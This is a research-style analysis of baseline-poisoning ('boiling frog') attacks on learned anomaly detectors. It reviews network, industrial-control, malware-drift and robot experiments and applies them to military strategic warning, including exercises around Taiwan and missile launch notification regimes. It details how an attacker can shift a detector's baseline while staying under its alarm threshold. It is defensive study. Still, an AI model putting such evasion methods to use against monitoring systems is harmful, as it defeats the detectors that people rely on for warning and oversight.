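So far the adversary has chosen every observation. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that it supplies only a share $\nu$ of them, between 0 and 1. The rest are ordinary and scatter around the original average. The detector has a fading memory.

Each adversarial observation still pushes the displacement up by $1/n$. Each ordinary one pulls the average back toward its starting point, by $D/n$ on average, so the pull grows stronger the further the average has moved. Push and pull balance when

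$$\nu = (1-\nu)\,D, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, however long the adversary continues. For $D=3$ the balance lies at $\nu = 0.75$, so the adversary needs more than 75 percent of the data. Kloft and Laskov also give the expected progress after $i$ observations:

$$E(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

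In the launcher example, the share could be the fraction of weeks in which the base follows the plan. In the other weeks it goes back to 20 launchers, perhaps because crews need leave.

| Share of weeks that follow the plan | Upper limit of the expected average | Weeks until the expected average reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5 | never |
| 20% | 22.5 | never |
| 50% | 30 | never |
| 75% | 50 | never quite |
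| 80% | 60 | 360 |
| 90% | 110 | 211 |
| 100% | no limit | 156 |

The limit is a real obstacle for a network intruder. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to web servers at a German research institute and took 20 known exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. To make the detector accept an exploit, an attacker had to move the average by between 0.06 and 0.18 of the threshold. The formula predicted that the attacker would have to supply roughly 5 to 15 percent of all traffic. For the most demanding exploit they simulated, the predicted share was 15.2 percent, and the attack succeeded with 16 percent and failed with 14. For the easiest, the predicted share was 5.5 percent, and the attack succeeded with 6 percent and failed with 4.5. Even these shares could be very hard to supply on a busy site.

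The defense was much weaker when the attacker controlled all new data. The detector began with 250 harmless requests and used the rule that replaces the most similar observation. The attacker needed to add only 2 to 35 percent as many requests as the original 250. Progress was about half as fast as the $i/n$ formula predicts for fading memory, partly because real requests cannot take every value the mathematics requires.

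A state may generate nearly all the observations of its own forces, which puts it much closer to full control of the data. A displacement that a web attacker with 10 percent of the traffic cannot achieve would not slow a state that supplies all the data. This is the most important difference between the two settings, although it rests on reasoning about who produces the data, not on a military test.

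The state's share of the data depends on which observations the detector averages. If one model pooled observations from 20 similar bases and only one base took part in the plan, that base would supply 5 percent of the data and could move the average by at most about half a launcher. A government could order all 20 to take part, though at far greater expense. Pooling data from several countries would limit the state's share more firmly, but the resulting average would not describe any one country's normal behavior well.

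The 75 percent figure also assumes that the detector keeps learning from ordinary observations after the average has moved away from them, which Kloft and Laskov themselves call "somewhat unrealistic". In the launcher example, an ordinary week of 20 lies outside the threshold once the average passes 30. If the detector discards such weeks, they stop pulling the average back. A share slightly above 50 percent is then enough to push the average past 30 and, given time, to 50.

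### Halting the learning when false alarms rise

The ordinary weeks that the detector discards still raise alerts, and Kloft and Laskov use those alerts for their second safeguard. The operator chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, $\alpha$. If the detector starts to flag more ordinary observations than that, it stops learning and goes back to an earlier baseline that the operator considers safe. The expected displacement then stays below

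$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0, this is the earlier limit, $\nu/(1-\nu)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 percent, the value they chose for web traffic, the share needed for a displacement of 3 falls only from 75 to about 74.9 percent. The limit therefore barely changes with the safeguard, and it does not depend on the detector learning from observations it has flagged.

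Stopping the learning in response to alerts could work even better at the launcher base than the formula suggests, provided that some ordinary weeks remain. Once the average had passed 30, every ordinary week, with its 20 launchers, would raise an alert. A strict operator would then stop the learning, leaving the average 20 short of what the adversary needs.

But a state that controls the activity in every week can avoid having any ordinary weeks. It can keep each count just inside the threshold, so the false-alarm rate stays at zero and the learning never stops. The safeguard therefore fails when the adversary is strongest, because it relies on innocent data outside the adversary's control.

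Infrequent observations also make the false-alarm rate hard to estimate. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence. A busy web server provides many observations in that time, but a base observed once a week provides only 52 a year. At a rate of 0.5 percent, that means one false alarm about every four years, so the adversary could finish its 156 weeks before anyone had a usable estimate. Daily observations would help, although launchers that stay out for several days make one day's count resemble the next.

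Their test for false alarms carries over better. It used 500 harmless requests held out of training. An operator could likewise test the current detector on old weeks from the launcher base. The state cannot change weeks that the operator has already stored. The detector would raise alerts on them as soon as the average passed 30, which happens after one year with fading memory. But the old weeks would also look abnormal if the base had simply grown, so the test would show that normal had moved but not whether someone had moved it on purpose.

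### Assumptions behind the numbers

The figure of 156 weeks holds only if the adversary knows the detector exactly. A base unsure of the threshold would have to leave a margin. If it stayed 5 above the average instead of 10, the climb would take 312 weeks with fading memory and about 400 years with full memory. Kloft and Laskov consider it acceptable to overestimate an attacker in a security analysis because underestimating one would be a more serious mistake. For a defender, 156 weeks is therefore the worst case with fading memory, but the climb takes less time with a rolling window.

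The detector is also very simple, with a fixed threshold and clean starting data. Kloft and Laskov don't let the
threshold change because people usually set it by hand after inspecting alarms, and they warn that a learned threshold would give an attacker a second thing to poison. Their results also cover detectors that first transform the data mathematically and can therefore learn normal regions with complicated shapes, but they don't automatically extend to neural networks, for which the evidence comes from experiments.

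Finally, no person reviews the observations that the detector accepts. This matters because the fastest strategy is conspicuous. Suppose that ordinary weekly counts at the base follow a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 3. A count of 30 or more would then occur by chance about once in 2,300 weeks, but the strategy calls for a count that high in the first week and a higher count every week after that.

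The average could also reveal the plan. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) analyzes a similar average, which a program updates from a stream of data partly supplied by an attacker. Even without an attacker, the average keeps fluctuating around the true mean, and if the data follow a bell curve, so do the fluctuations. For the launcher base, their standard deviation would be about 0.3 launchers. The plan raises the average by 0.19 launchers a week, so an analyst with a graph of the average could tell the rise from chance after about five weeks. The analyst would still have to find out why the base had become busier.

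## What have experiments with poisoned detectors found?

Kloft and Laskov's theorems apply to a detector that averages its observations. Researchers have also tried to poison detectors that learn more complicated patterns, in computer networks, water plants, a simulated chemical plant and malware filters. None of these experiments used military data, so any lessons for warning systems are inferred from other fields.

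### Slow attacks on computer networks

Two early studies found that small steps could get past defenses that would stop a large one. One of them, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), tested attacks on detectors that watch traffic across a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry data over long distances. The detectors used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in many measurements, and they flagged traffic that did not fit those patterns. The attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, while the detector is learning, so that a later attack fits the learned patterns better. When the attacker did this slowly, in small steps, a method called "Boiling Frog", the attack needed much less chaff and only moderately more time. Even small attacks undermined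 a detector that otherwise worked well.

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012, first presented in 2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues studied network coordinate systems, which place computers on an imaginary map so that the distance between any two predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Earlier researchers had shown that false reports from computers in the system could disrupt the map, and had proposed filters to discard reports that looked abnormal. The frog-boiling attack got past these filters and caused more disruption than the earlier attacks. Chan-Tin and colleagues concluded that filtering out abnormal reports could not secure these systems by itself.

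### A water-plant detector, tested twice

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion about industrial detectors in *Can't Boil This Frog*. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A network trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alert. The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, which recorded 51 sensor readings and control settings every second. In a typical attack, someone falsifies the reading of a tank's water level so that the controller lets the tank overflow.

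The attacker in the experiment knows the network, the threshold and the retraining schedule, and can falsify a sensor's readings. The detector learns only from data that has not raised an alert. The attacker therefore creates a slightly false sequence of readings, checks that it raises no alert, retrains the network on it, and repeats this with sequences closer to the planned attack.

Kravchik and Shabtai could hide only four of ten attacks on the plant, and only after reducing their size. One of the four needed no poisoning, because the error it produced was already below the detector's threshold of 0.2. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, the detector caught that attack and no poisoning could hide it. Poisoning could not hide the other three once the detector was given two more related signals.

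Later the same year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported almost the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They used the same plant, the same kind of network and an equally well-informed attacker.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai |
|---|---|---|
| Plant attacks tested | 10 | 7 |
| Source of the attack data | Recordings of real attacks, reduced in size | Normal recordings, altered to imitate the attacks |
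| Signals in each model | 2, later 4 for three of the attacks | 3 or 4 |
| Attacks hidden | 4, and none after the changes to signals or threshold | 7 with short sequences, 6 with longer ones |

These successes took between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. They used a simple method that moves straight toward the attack in the largest steps that raise no alert.

The choice of signals cannot explain the reversal. For two of the attacks, both studies gave the detector the same four signals, the same threshold and sequences of two readings. Kravchik and Shabtai found no poisoning that worked, even for a much reduced attack, but in the later study poisoning worked with two poisoned sequences for one attack and one for the other.

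The most likely explanation is that the attack data changed. In the recordings of real attacks, some false readings were far outside the range of the training data. One sensor reached 1.8 on a scale where its normal maximum was 1. The recordings also lack the true water level during an attack, so the poisoning had no natural starting point. In the later study, the researchers took normal data and altered the attacked sensor's readings, which gave them the starting point and the target. They also changed how they scaled the data. In tests on artificial waves, the threshold stayed at 0.2 while the wave's full range shrank from 2 to 1, so the detector allowed twice as much error relative to the signal.

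This explanation is an inference from the two designs. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the later study, does not cite the earlier result. Both later papers also report that the threshold could have been as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant's data, so the poisoned detectors, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, were less strict than they needed to be.

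### A plant that reacts to the poison

The 2022 paper also used a simulated chemical plant, whose controllers correct disturbances, because recorded data cannot respond to an attacker as a working plant can. The attacker wanted to force a shutdown without an early alert, and succeeded in all four scenarios after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. In one scenario the detector raised alerts, but only just before the shutdown.

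The attacker needed predictive models because poisoning could itself shut the plant down, and the same attack might work at one hour and fail at another. The researchers used data from many simulated attacks to train one model to predict how other readings would react and another to predict shutdowns. The attacker then waited until the predicted chance of a shutdown exceeded 80 percent. A state cannot rehearse this way against an opponent's warning system. Its exercises may also provoke a reaction, as Egypt's did in 1973 when Israel went on Blue-White alert, and it cannot rerun them with different timing.

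The 2022 paper also tested poison designed for the wrong model. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of neural network, although it reduced that network's error. When only the training method differed, the poison worked much more often. The paper's text gives success rates of 40 and 28 percent for two other training methods, but its table of individual results implies 13 and 9 successes out of 16. Running two detectors side by side, one processing 2 readings at a time and the other 22, made poisoning harder. For the larger of two test attacks, the attacker needed 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 8 and 5 against the detectors separately.

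### Attacks recorded as normal

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues tested what happens when attack data ends up in the training set labeled "normal", which can happen through sabotage or bad record-keeping. They trained 11 kinds of detector on data from the same Singapore plant after adding attack observations at random, adding the attack observations that most resembled average normal data, or adding small random errors to normal observations. The contamination ranged from 1 to 10 percent of the clean training set, or roughly 2,800 to 27,700 observations for most of the detectors.

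Adding attack observations did the most damage, especially to detectors that score an observation by its distance from its neighbors or by the density of observations around it. Four other detectors, including one based on PCA, stayed fairly stable, and the neural networks fell in between. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination. Random errors had little effect, but the test was mild because the errors were typically only 15 percent as large as each measurement's usual variation.

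The experiment may exaggerate the weakness of the neighbor-based detectors. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided individual observations between training and testing, instead of keeping each attack's observations together. Observations a second apart can be almost identical, so a contaminated training set could contain near-copies of the attacks in the test, and a detector that looks for close neighbors would find them.

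The stability of the PCA detector does not contradict the results of Rubinstein and colleagues, who designed their chaff to mislead PCA. Ozbek and colleagues instead added the same data for every detector. Their attacker knows the measurements and the general method but does not calculate the most damaging data for a particular model.

For a warning system, the closest equivalent would be a full rehearsal of attack preparations that ends peacefully and is recorded as normal. A single rehearsal would hardly change the baseline of a detector that averages its observations. But a neighbor-based detector, which compares each week with the most similar week in its memory, could treat the very next mobilization as normal because it would already have an example. A state that mobilizes fully and then stands down, as Egypt did, might therefore mislead this kind of detector without keeping its forces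 at a high level for years.

### Attacks on tools that look for drift

Some programs look for drift rather than directly for attacks, meaning they check whether new data still resembles the data another program learned from. In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked two such drift detectors, alongside a program that separates malware from harmless software, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass as harmless and stay out of the group that the drift detector sent for human inspection. In most tests, this group contained the 500 files that had drifted most, or roughly 8 and 12 percent of the two collections of new files, which held about 6,200 and 4,100 files.

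The attacker knew only a tenth of the original training files and had to build substitute models from them. It could add features to a file but not remove any, because removing them might break the program. In one collection it could safely change only 17 of 2,381 measured features.

Yang and colleagues tested two approaches:

- For evasion, the attacker calculates a pattern of added features that makes malware look harmless, and adds it to a finished malicious file.
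- For poisoning, the attacker first adds the same pattern to harmless files and gets them into the training data. After retraining, the program may associate the pattern with harmless software and accept malware that carries it.

Because the poisoned files really are harmless, this is clean-label poisoning.

Whereas the detector in the water-plant tests discarded readings that raised alerts, the defender here picks out the most drifted files when retraining, has people label them roughly, and adds them to the training data. The attacker therefore wants its poisoned files to attract attention. A military counterpart would be an unusual exercise that analysts examine, correctly judge harmless, and add to the baseline because it was unusual.

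Some attacks that fooled the malware classifier worked poorly against the drift detectors. One plausible reason is that a classifier can label a file harmless even if it resembles no harmless file in the training data. Adding a second tool that checks for something different can therefore make the attacker's task harder. Yang and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage by assuming that every file added during retraining was poisoned.

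Drift alarms are also an uncertain sign of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) changed the labels on data from internet-connected devices and tested five classifiers that learn continuously. When 40 percent of the training examples were mislabeled, one classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 19 percent, and its drift alarm went off 15 times, compared with none on clean data. Another classifier's alarm went off 13 times whether or not the data was poisoned. That classifier's accuracy did not fall, but its scores match those of a program that puts every observation in the most common class. All five classifiers learn from labeled examples of each class, so the results are little evidence of how poisoning would affect a detector that learns only what is normal.

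### Gradual drift against a fixed baseline

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a preprint from March, Hong (2026) studied slow changes to the sensor readings of four simulated robots. Each robot had a "world model", a program that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Hong let each robot run normally for 300 steps, then gradually corrupted its velocity readings for up to 700 more. Three kinds of detector checked for unusual prediction errors. Hong tried 16 intensities of drift, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and ran 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

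When the corruption grew steadily, every kind of detector had a threshold rate of drift below which almost no episodes led to an alert and slightly above which almost all did. The threshold depended on both the detector and the robot. In one family of detectors, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and from 0.007 to 0.012 for a one-legged robot called Hopper. Changing the world model's size hardly affected it. A formula based on the detector's settings predicted the threshold well for most of the individual robots, but poorly across robots. A threshold measured on one system would therefore be a poor estimate of the threshold on another.

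Hopper also often fell before any detector reacted. At an intensity of 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data to detect it. Hopper was unstable to begin with and fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift.

Hong's most striking claim is that the detectors are blind to periodic drift, in which the corruption rises and falls in a regular cycle. No detector caught it at any intensity. But the two kinds of drift differ greatly in size at the same intensity $e$. After $t$ steps of drift, the readings are off by

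$$\text{linear: } e\,t, \qquad\qquad \text{periodic: } e\,\sin(2\pi \cdot 0.01\,t).$$

Linear drift reaches $700e$ by the end of a full episode, while periodic drift never exceeds $e$. At an intensity of $e=0.01$, the linear error therefore reaches 7 and the periodic error only 0.01. Hong reports that at this intensity linear drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it near normal. Because the errors are such different sizes, this comparison cannot show that the detectors miss periodic drift because it is periodic.

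The size of the periodic drift does not fully explain why the detectors missed it. The most sensitive HalfCheetah detectors caught linear drift at an intensity of about 0.0003, or an error of at most $700 \times 0.0003 = 0.21$. Hong tested periodic drift up to 0.5, more than twice as large, and the detectors still missed it. They may therefore have a real blind spot for periodic drift.

Hong's explanation for it, that positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle, is doubtful because the detectors use the squared prediction error, which is never negative. The world model may instead carry the corruption forward. Even at an intensity of 0.5, the periodic error changes by only about 0.03 per step, so a model that starts from the current corrupted reading might predict the next one quite well. A fair test would match the two kinds of drift by their actual size and check whether the world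 model behaves this way.

Hong's detectors also do not retrain on the drifting data. They compare new errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. The experiment therefore measures how much change a fixed detector will miss, and does not directly test baseline shaping. Steady drift accumulates relative to a fixed baseline, so a rate that goes unnoticed for 700 steps might well raise an alert in a longer test.

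### From water plants to armed forces

A military warning system would have far fewer observations than these experiments used. The Singapore plant produced hundreds of thousands of records in seven days of normal operation, while a weekly count at a missile base produces 52 a year. Each exercise would make up a larger share of the training data, which helps the adversary. But Kravchik and colleagues note that a poisoned sequence must cover at least one full cycle of a periodic signal to look natural. If that cycle is a year of military training, even 11 poisoned sequences would take 11 years.

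Examples of real attacks would be scarcer still. Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds using thousands of labeled attack observations. A defender may have no record of this particular rival preparing for war, and so be unable to check whether a retrained detector would still catch those preparations. In the water-plant experiments, the attacker tested the planned attack after each round of poisoning and stopped when it no longer raised an alert. A state without access to its opponent's detector couldn't run that test, so it would also have to guess whether it had poisoned the detector enough.

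Extra sensors may also help less against a real exercise than against a hacker. When a hacker falsifies the level in a water tank, accurate readings from pumps and pipes can contradict it. A real exercise involves actual launcher movements, radio traffic and supply trucks, so the readings from different sensors agree. Adding other types of sensor helps mainly when an attack requires something that the exercises leave out.

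Nobody reviewed the accepted data in the industrial experiments, although Kravchik and colleagues thought a long campaign would be more likely to attract an operator's attention. Weekly counts are few enough that analysts could examine every one, which the defenders in the malware study could not do with thousands of files. The analysts would still have to judge why activity had risen.

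## What could test launches and exercises teach a warning system?

An adversary can shape a baseline only if the detector keeps learning from the adversary's behavior. Public sources describe several machine-learning tools for strategic warning, but none cited here shows that a government's tool retrains automatically on a rival's recent military activity. None documents a case in which launches or exercises shifted a military detector's baseline, either. Estimates of the effect therefore have to rest on how states test missiles, hold exercises and announce them in advance.

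### Tools in use and tools only proposed

The most detailed public survey is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It draws on interviews with British and American officials who produce or use conflict forecasts, along with academics and people in industry. The report found that people still do most of the work of strategic warning. Analysts use some AI tools for particular jobs, but agencies have not adopted them on a large scale, and no system consistently predicts when or where a crisis will break out.

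Existing models differ in how far ahead they look. Some score each country's risk of political instability years in advance, and others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. Models that predict where something will happen often look a week ahead or less, and users have applied them to the war in Ukraine and to the Taiwan Strait. These are the most similar to the hypothetical launcher detector, because analysts use them to survey where troops are and estimate where they might go next.

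Balakrishnan and colleagues report that Raven Sentry, a US military tool, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and that the company Rhombus Power used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They don't give error rates for either tool or describe how it was retrained. Raven Sentry probably had the easier task, because the Taliban's frequent attacks provided many examples. One correct prediction of a rare event like an invasion is weak evidence of a method's accuracy, because it doesn't show how many false predictions the same method would make.

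The survey describes frequent retraining only as a proposal, under which British and American agencies would build a family of models and review, retrain and reweight them overnight, with a person involved. An exercise could then affect the baseline by the next morning, although the reviewer might notice a trend. The survey also calls finding deliberately hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical challenge. Even without an adversary's interference, one interviewee observed, current systems tend to treat a new conflict like the last war in their training data.

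With enough data, a model can learn which indicators matter without analysts choosing them beforehand. This would make it harder for a state under observation to know which activities to repeat, but it might also make it harder for analysts to see which activities had changed the model's judgment.

There is even less public evidence about learned tools for missile warning. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues) lists AI that looks for anomalies in patterns of behavior among technologies that could improve warning, but it identifies no system in service. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), written for the US State Department, examines American, Russian and Chinese uses of AI. It lists poor training data and adversary action against AI systems among the technical problems that could increase nuclear risk. Its research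 ran from October 2021 to February 2022, so it cannot establish what the three countries use now.

### The radar filters of 2023

A warning system's settings can create a blind spot even if the system does no learning. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had drifted over Alaska, Canada and the contiguous United States. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, had tracked the balloon. Its commander at the time, General Glen VanHerck, said that NORAD had failed to detect earlier ones, which intelligence agencies identified only afterwards. He explained that the radars filtered objects by speed to keep slow-moving clutter from swamping the operators.

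NORAD then adjusted the filters to show smaller and slower objects. Officials said this partly explained a run of new detections, and fighters shot down three more objects between 10 and 12 February. President Joe Biden later said these were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The change reduced one kind of miss but probably added false alarms, as lowering a detection threshold does.

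The Chinese balloon case is a documented military case, but not one of baseline shaping. People set the radar filters, and there is no public evidence that China chose slow balloons to exploit them. The case suggests a problem for learned detectors, though. If a detector were trained only on the filtered radar data, its training data would contain none of the slow objects, and retraining it on newer data filtered the same way would not help.

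### What test launches can make familiar

States usually test long-range missiles from a few sites toward a few impact areas. An observer can learn which launch pads they use, when in the year they test, and which ships and aircraft gather beforehand to track the flight. Repeated tests could make this activity look ordinary to a detector, which might then be less likely to flag crews preparing a missile at a familiar site.

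China's recent tests show that a baseline can be narrow even when launches are frequent. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum study of launch notices (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026), reports that China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined. China does not normally fire them eastward, but on 25 September 2024 it launched an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) more than 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. A detector trained on China's usual tests would have had many launches to learn from but almost none like this one. If China repeated the flight every year, the site and direction would gradually become part of the baseline.

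An adversary would find it much harder to mislead a warning system about where a missile will land. A ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, and the defender can then use radar to calculate roughly where it will come down. The defender can therefore soon distinguish a test over empty ocean from an attack on its territory. A state could make an attack trajectory familiar only by repeatedly firing missiles at the country it wanted to surprise. Warheads that glide or maneuver weaken this check because they can change course later.

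Alberque and colleagues explain that under a 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan, a ballistic missile on a test flight may not cross the border or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. It also may not fly within 40 kilometers of either line or land within 75 kilometers. A ballistic missile that crosses the border therefore cannot be a permitted test, however many tests the two countries hold. But the flight may last only minutes, so this difference between a test and an attack could appear too late to be of much use.

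A large number of launches is also hard to disguise as testing. Suppose a state tests 50 missiles a year, one at a time. A detector that counts only launches per year might not flag 50 launches within ten minutes, because 50 is a normal year's total. A detector that also counts launches per minute would have no precedent for them. A single missile is harder to distinguish from a test, because for the first few minutes it could look just like the tests before it. Repeated tests may therefore offer some cover for the start of a very small attack, but little for a large one.

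### What exercises can make familiar

An exercise can involve much more of an attack than a missile test can. Troops, ships and launchers can go through nearly every preparation and stop before anyone fires at the enemy. The following comparison is an inference from what exercises and wars demand of armed forces:

| Activity | What repeated exercises can make familiar | What an attack might still require |
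|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Some launchers, aircraft and ships leave their bases for field sites | Most of the force leaves at once and stays away |
| Logistics | Trucks and ferries move fuel and ammunition forward | Supplies for weeks of fighting, including blood and spare parts |
| Communications | Radio traffic rises, or units practice silence | Orders reach civil defense and forces outside the exercise |
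| Alert levels | Crews cancel leave and stand ready for a few days | Forces across the country prepare for retaliation |

A state could add any item in the last column to an exercise, but that would cost more and might alarm the opponent, as the recall of reservists did in 1968. An attacker is therefore most likely to leave out of its exercises the preparations that are expensive, politically awkward or useful only in a real war. A detector trained only on transport and radio traffic would miss these preparations.

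A detector that treated every large exercise as preparation for war could also contribute to starting one. Hersman and colleagues warn that analysts who predict a mobilization or a sudden invasion could give their government a reason to take military action before its opportunity passes. The rival, knowing it is being watched, might feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them.

### Chinese exercises around Taiwan

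In February 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said that the United States was very close to the point where, on any given day, "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025), meaning signs that China was about to attack Taiwan. Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025) reports that he called China's maneuvers rehearsals and suggested that AI would be very effective at finding such signs.

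Paparo's main evidence was the growth of China's summer exercises, from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024. The 2024 exercise also involved 150 naval vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft, whose crews practiced breaching obstacles and moving inland to fight in cities. He gave these figures in a speech that also called for faster weapons purchases, so he had a reason to stress the danger. He did not claim that an exercise had already deceived an American warning system.

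Three months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported, he rejected the comparison with a slowly boiled frog. "We notice quick change," he said. He called the growth a "rapid boil" that went in steps from one brigade to six to 42. His two remarks are compatible, because a commander can see that exercises have grown and still not know whether the next one will end in an attack.

Whether growth in the brigade counts sped up or slowed down also depends on how it is measured. The exercises grew by 5 brigades in the first year and then by an average of 18 a year over the next two, so absolute growth sped up. But the count rose sixfold in the first year and then sevenfold over two years, or about 2.6-fold a year, so proportional growth slowed. A detector that tracks absolute growth could treat the 2024 exercise as a sharp break, while one that tracks ratios could treat it as part of a weakening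 trend. An averaging detector that learned from only these three exercises would have a baseline of about 16 brigades, so a second exercise with 42 would still look unusual, but a neighbor-based detector would immediately treat it as normal.

The size of the Chinese navy's amphibious fleet limits how much further the exercises can grow. The 2024 exercise involved two-thirds of the fleet, according to The Washington Times. If an invasion needed the whole fleet, a count of amphibious ships would rise above that exercise's level by only the remaining third. As routine exercises come closer to full strength, a detector would have to rely more on other evidence, such as medical supplies or civilian ships that the navy had taken over.

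A blockade would be easier to hide than an invasion. Paparo said that China often rehearses closing off an area around Taiwan, and on its first day a real blockade might involve the same ships in the same positions. It would differ from a rehearsal once the ships stopped merchant vessels or failed to return to port, so counting ships could not give early warning of a blockade, however good the baseline was.

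China also gives little notice. It announced the drills Joint Sword-2024A, Joint Sword-2024B and Strait Thunder-2025A on the mornings they began. In 2014 it signed a memorandum with the United States on notifying major military activities, but Alberque and colleagues point out that the memorandum is non-binding and does not require either side to announce anything in particular. An analyst trying to separate announced exercises from unexplained activity would have no announcement to use until ships and aircraft were already moving.

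### How states announce launches

In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance. Each notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads will land (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1988). The two countries exchange notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they set up in Washington and Moscow for this kind of message.

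The terms leave some room for vagueness:

- A notice remains valid for four days, and the state need not report a postponement within that time or a cancellation.
- For a submarine, the state may name only a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean.
- The state launching the missile decides how large an impact area to declare.

These terms protect the secrecy of submarines and allow for bad weather. They also mean a notice may describe only roughly what the other side should expect to see.

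The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends the practice to far more countries. Subscribing states agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of rocket, the launch period, the area and the planned direction. Alberque and colleagues put the number of subscribers at 145 in one place and 154 in another. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are not among them, and the code does not cover cruise missiles. Compliance has been uneven. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010.

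China has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has avoided one with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that it may fear helping American intelligence, because a notice shows the other side when and where to point its sensors. China did notify the United States and several other countries of its 2024 Pacific test. It also regularly issues public warnings to ships and aircraft before missile tests and live-fire exercises. These warnings mark an area as dangerous but need not explain why, so an analyst may have to guess what kind of event to expect.

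### How states announce exercises

Notification rules are weaker for exercises. Under the US-Soviet *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each side gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. The agreement does not require notice of any others.

The Vienna Document is the main agreement on giving notice of military exercises in Europe. The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including Russia and the United States, last revised it as a whole in 2011. It calls for 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds. The host must also invite foreign observers if at least 13,000 troops take part. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for the Zapad exercise of September 2017, just below that limit, while Western officials expected many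 more. States can plan exercises around these thresholds, just as an adversary can plan around a detector's threshold.

The document makes an exception for snap exercises, which commanders hold without warning their own troops. A state doesn't have to announce one until it begins, or invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. This lets armies test their actual readiness, but other countries get no notice during the hours when they most need an explanation.

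Russia held a snap exercise as it seized Crimea. On 26 February 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise readiness test for about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. Early the next day, armed men without insignia occupied government buildings in Crimea. Most of the exercising troops were elsewhere, but the exercise may have served to distract observers, to deter a Ukrainian response, or both.

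### What survived the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The 1988 and 1989 agreements have unlimited duration, and Alberque and colleagues cite an April 2025 State Department report confirming that both remain in force independently of New START.

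| Notice | Status after February 2026 |
|---|---|
| US-Russian launches, 1988 agreement | In force |
| One US-Russian bomber exercise a year, 1989 agreement | In force |
| Launches under the Hague Code | Code still operating, but notices are confidential |
| Indian and Pakistani ballistic missile tests | Agreement maintained |
| Missile and launcher locations under New START | Ended with the treaty |

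It is less certain that Russia and the United States still comply. In October 2023, after it had stopped implementing New START, Russia said it was still sending launch notices. Alberque and colleagues infer that both countries have continued since the treaty expired, because neither has accused the other of stopping. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because most information about compliance is confidential. The India-Pakistan entry is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, which lists the agreement among the measures the two countries maintain. However, Alberque and colleagues report that both countries have complained about missing notices.

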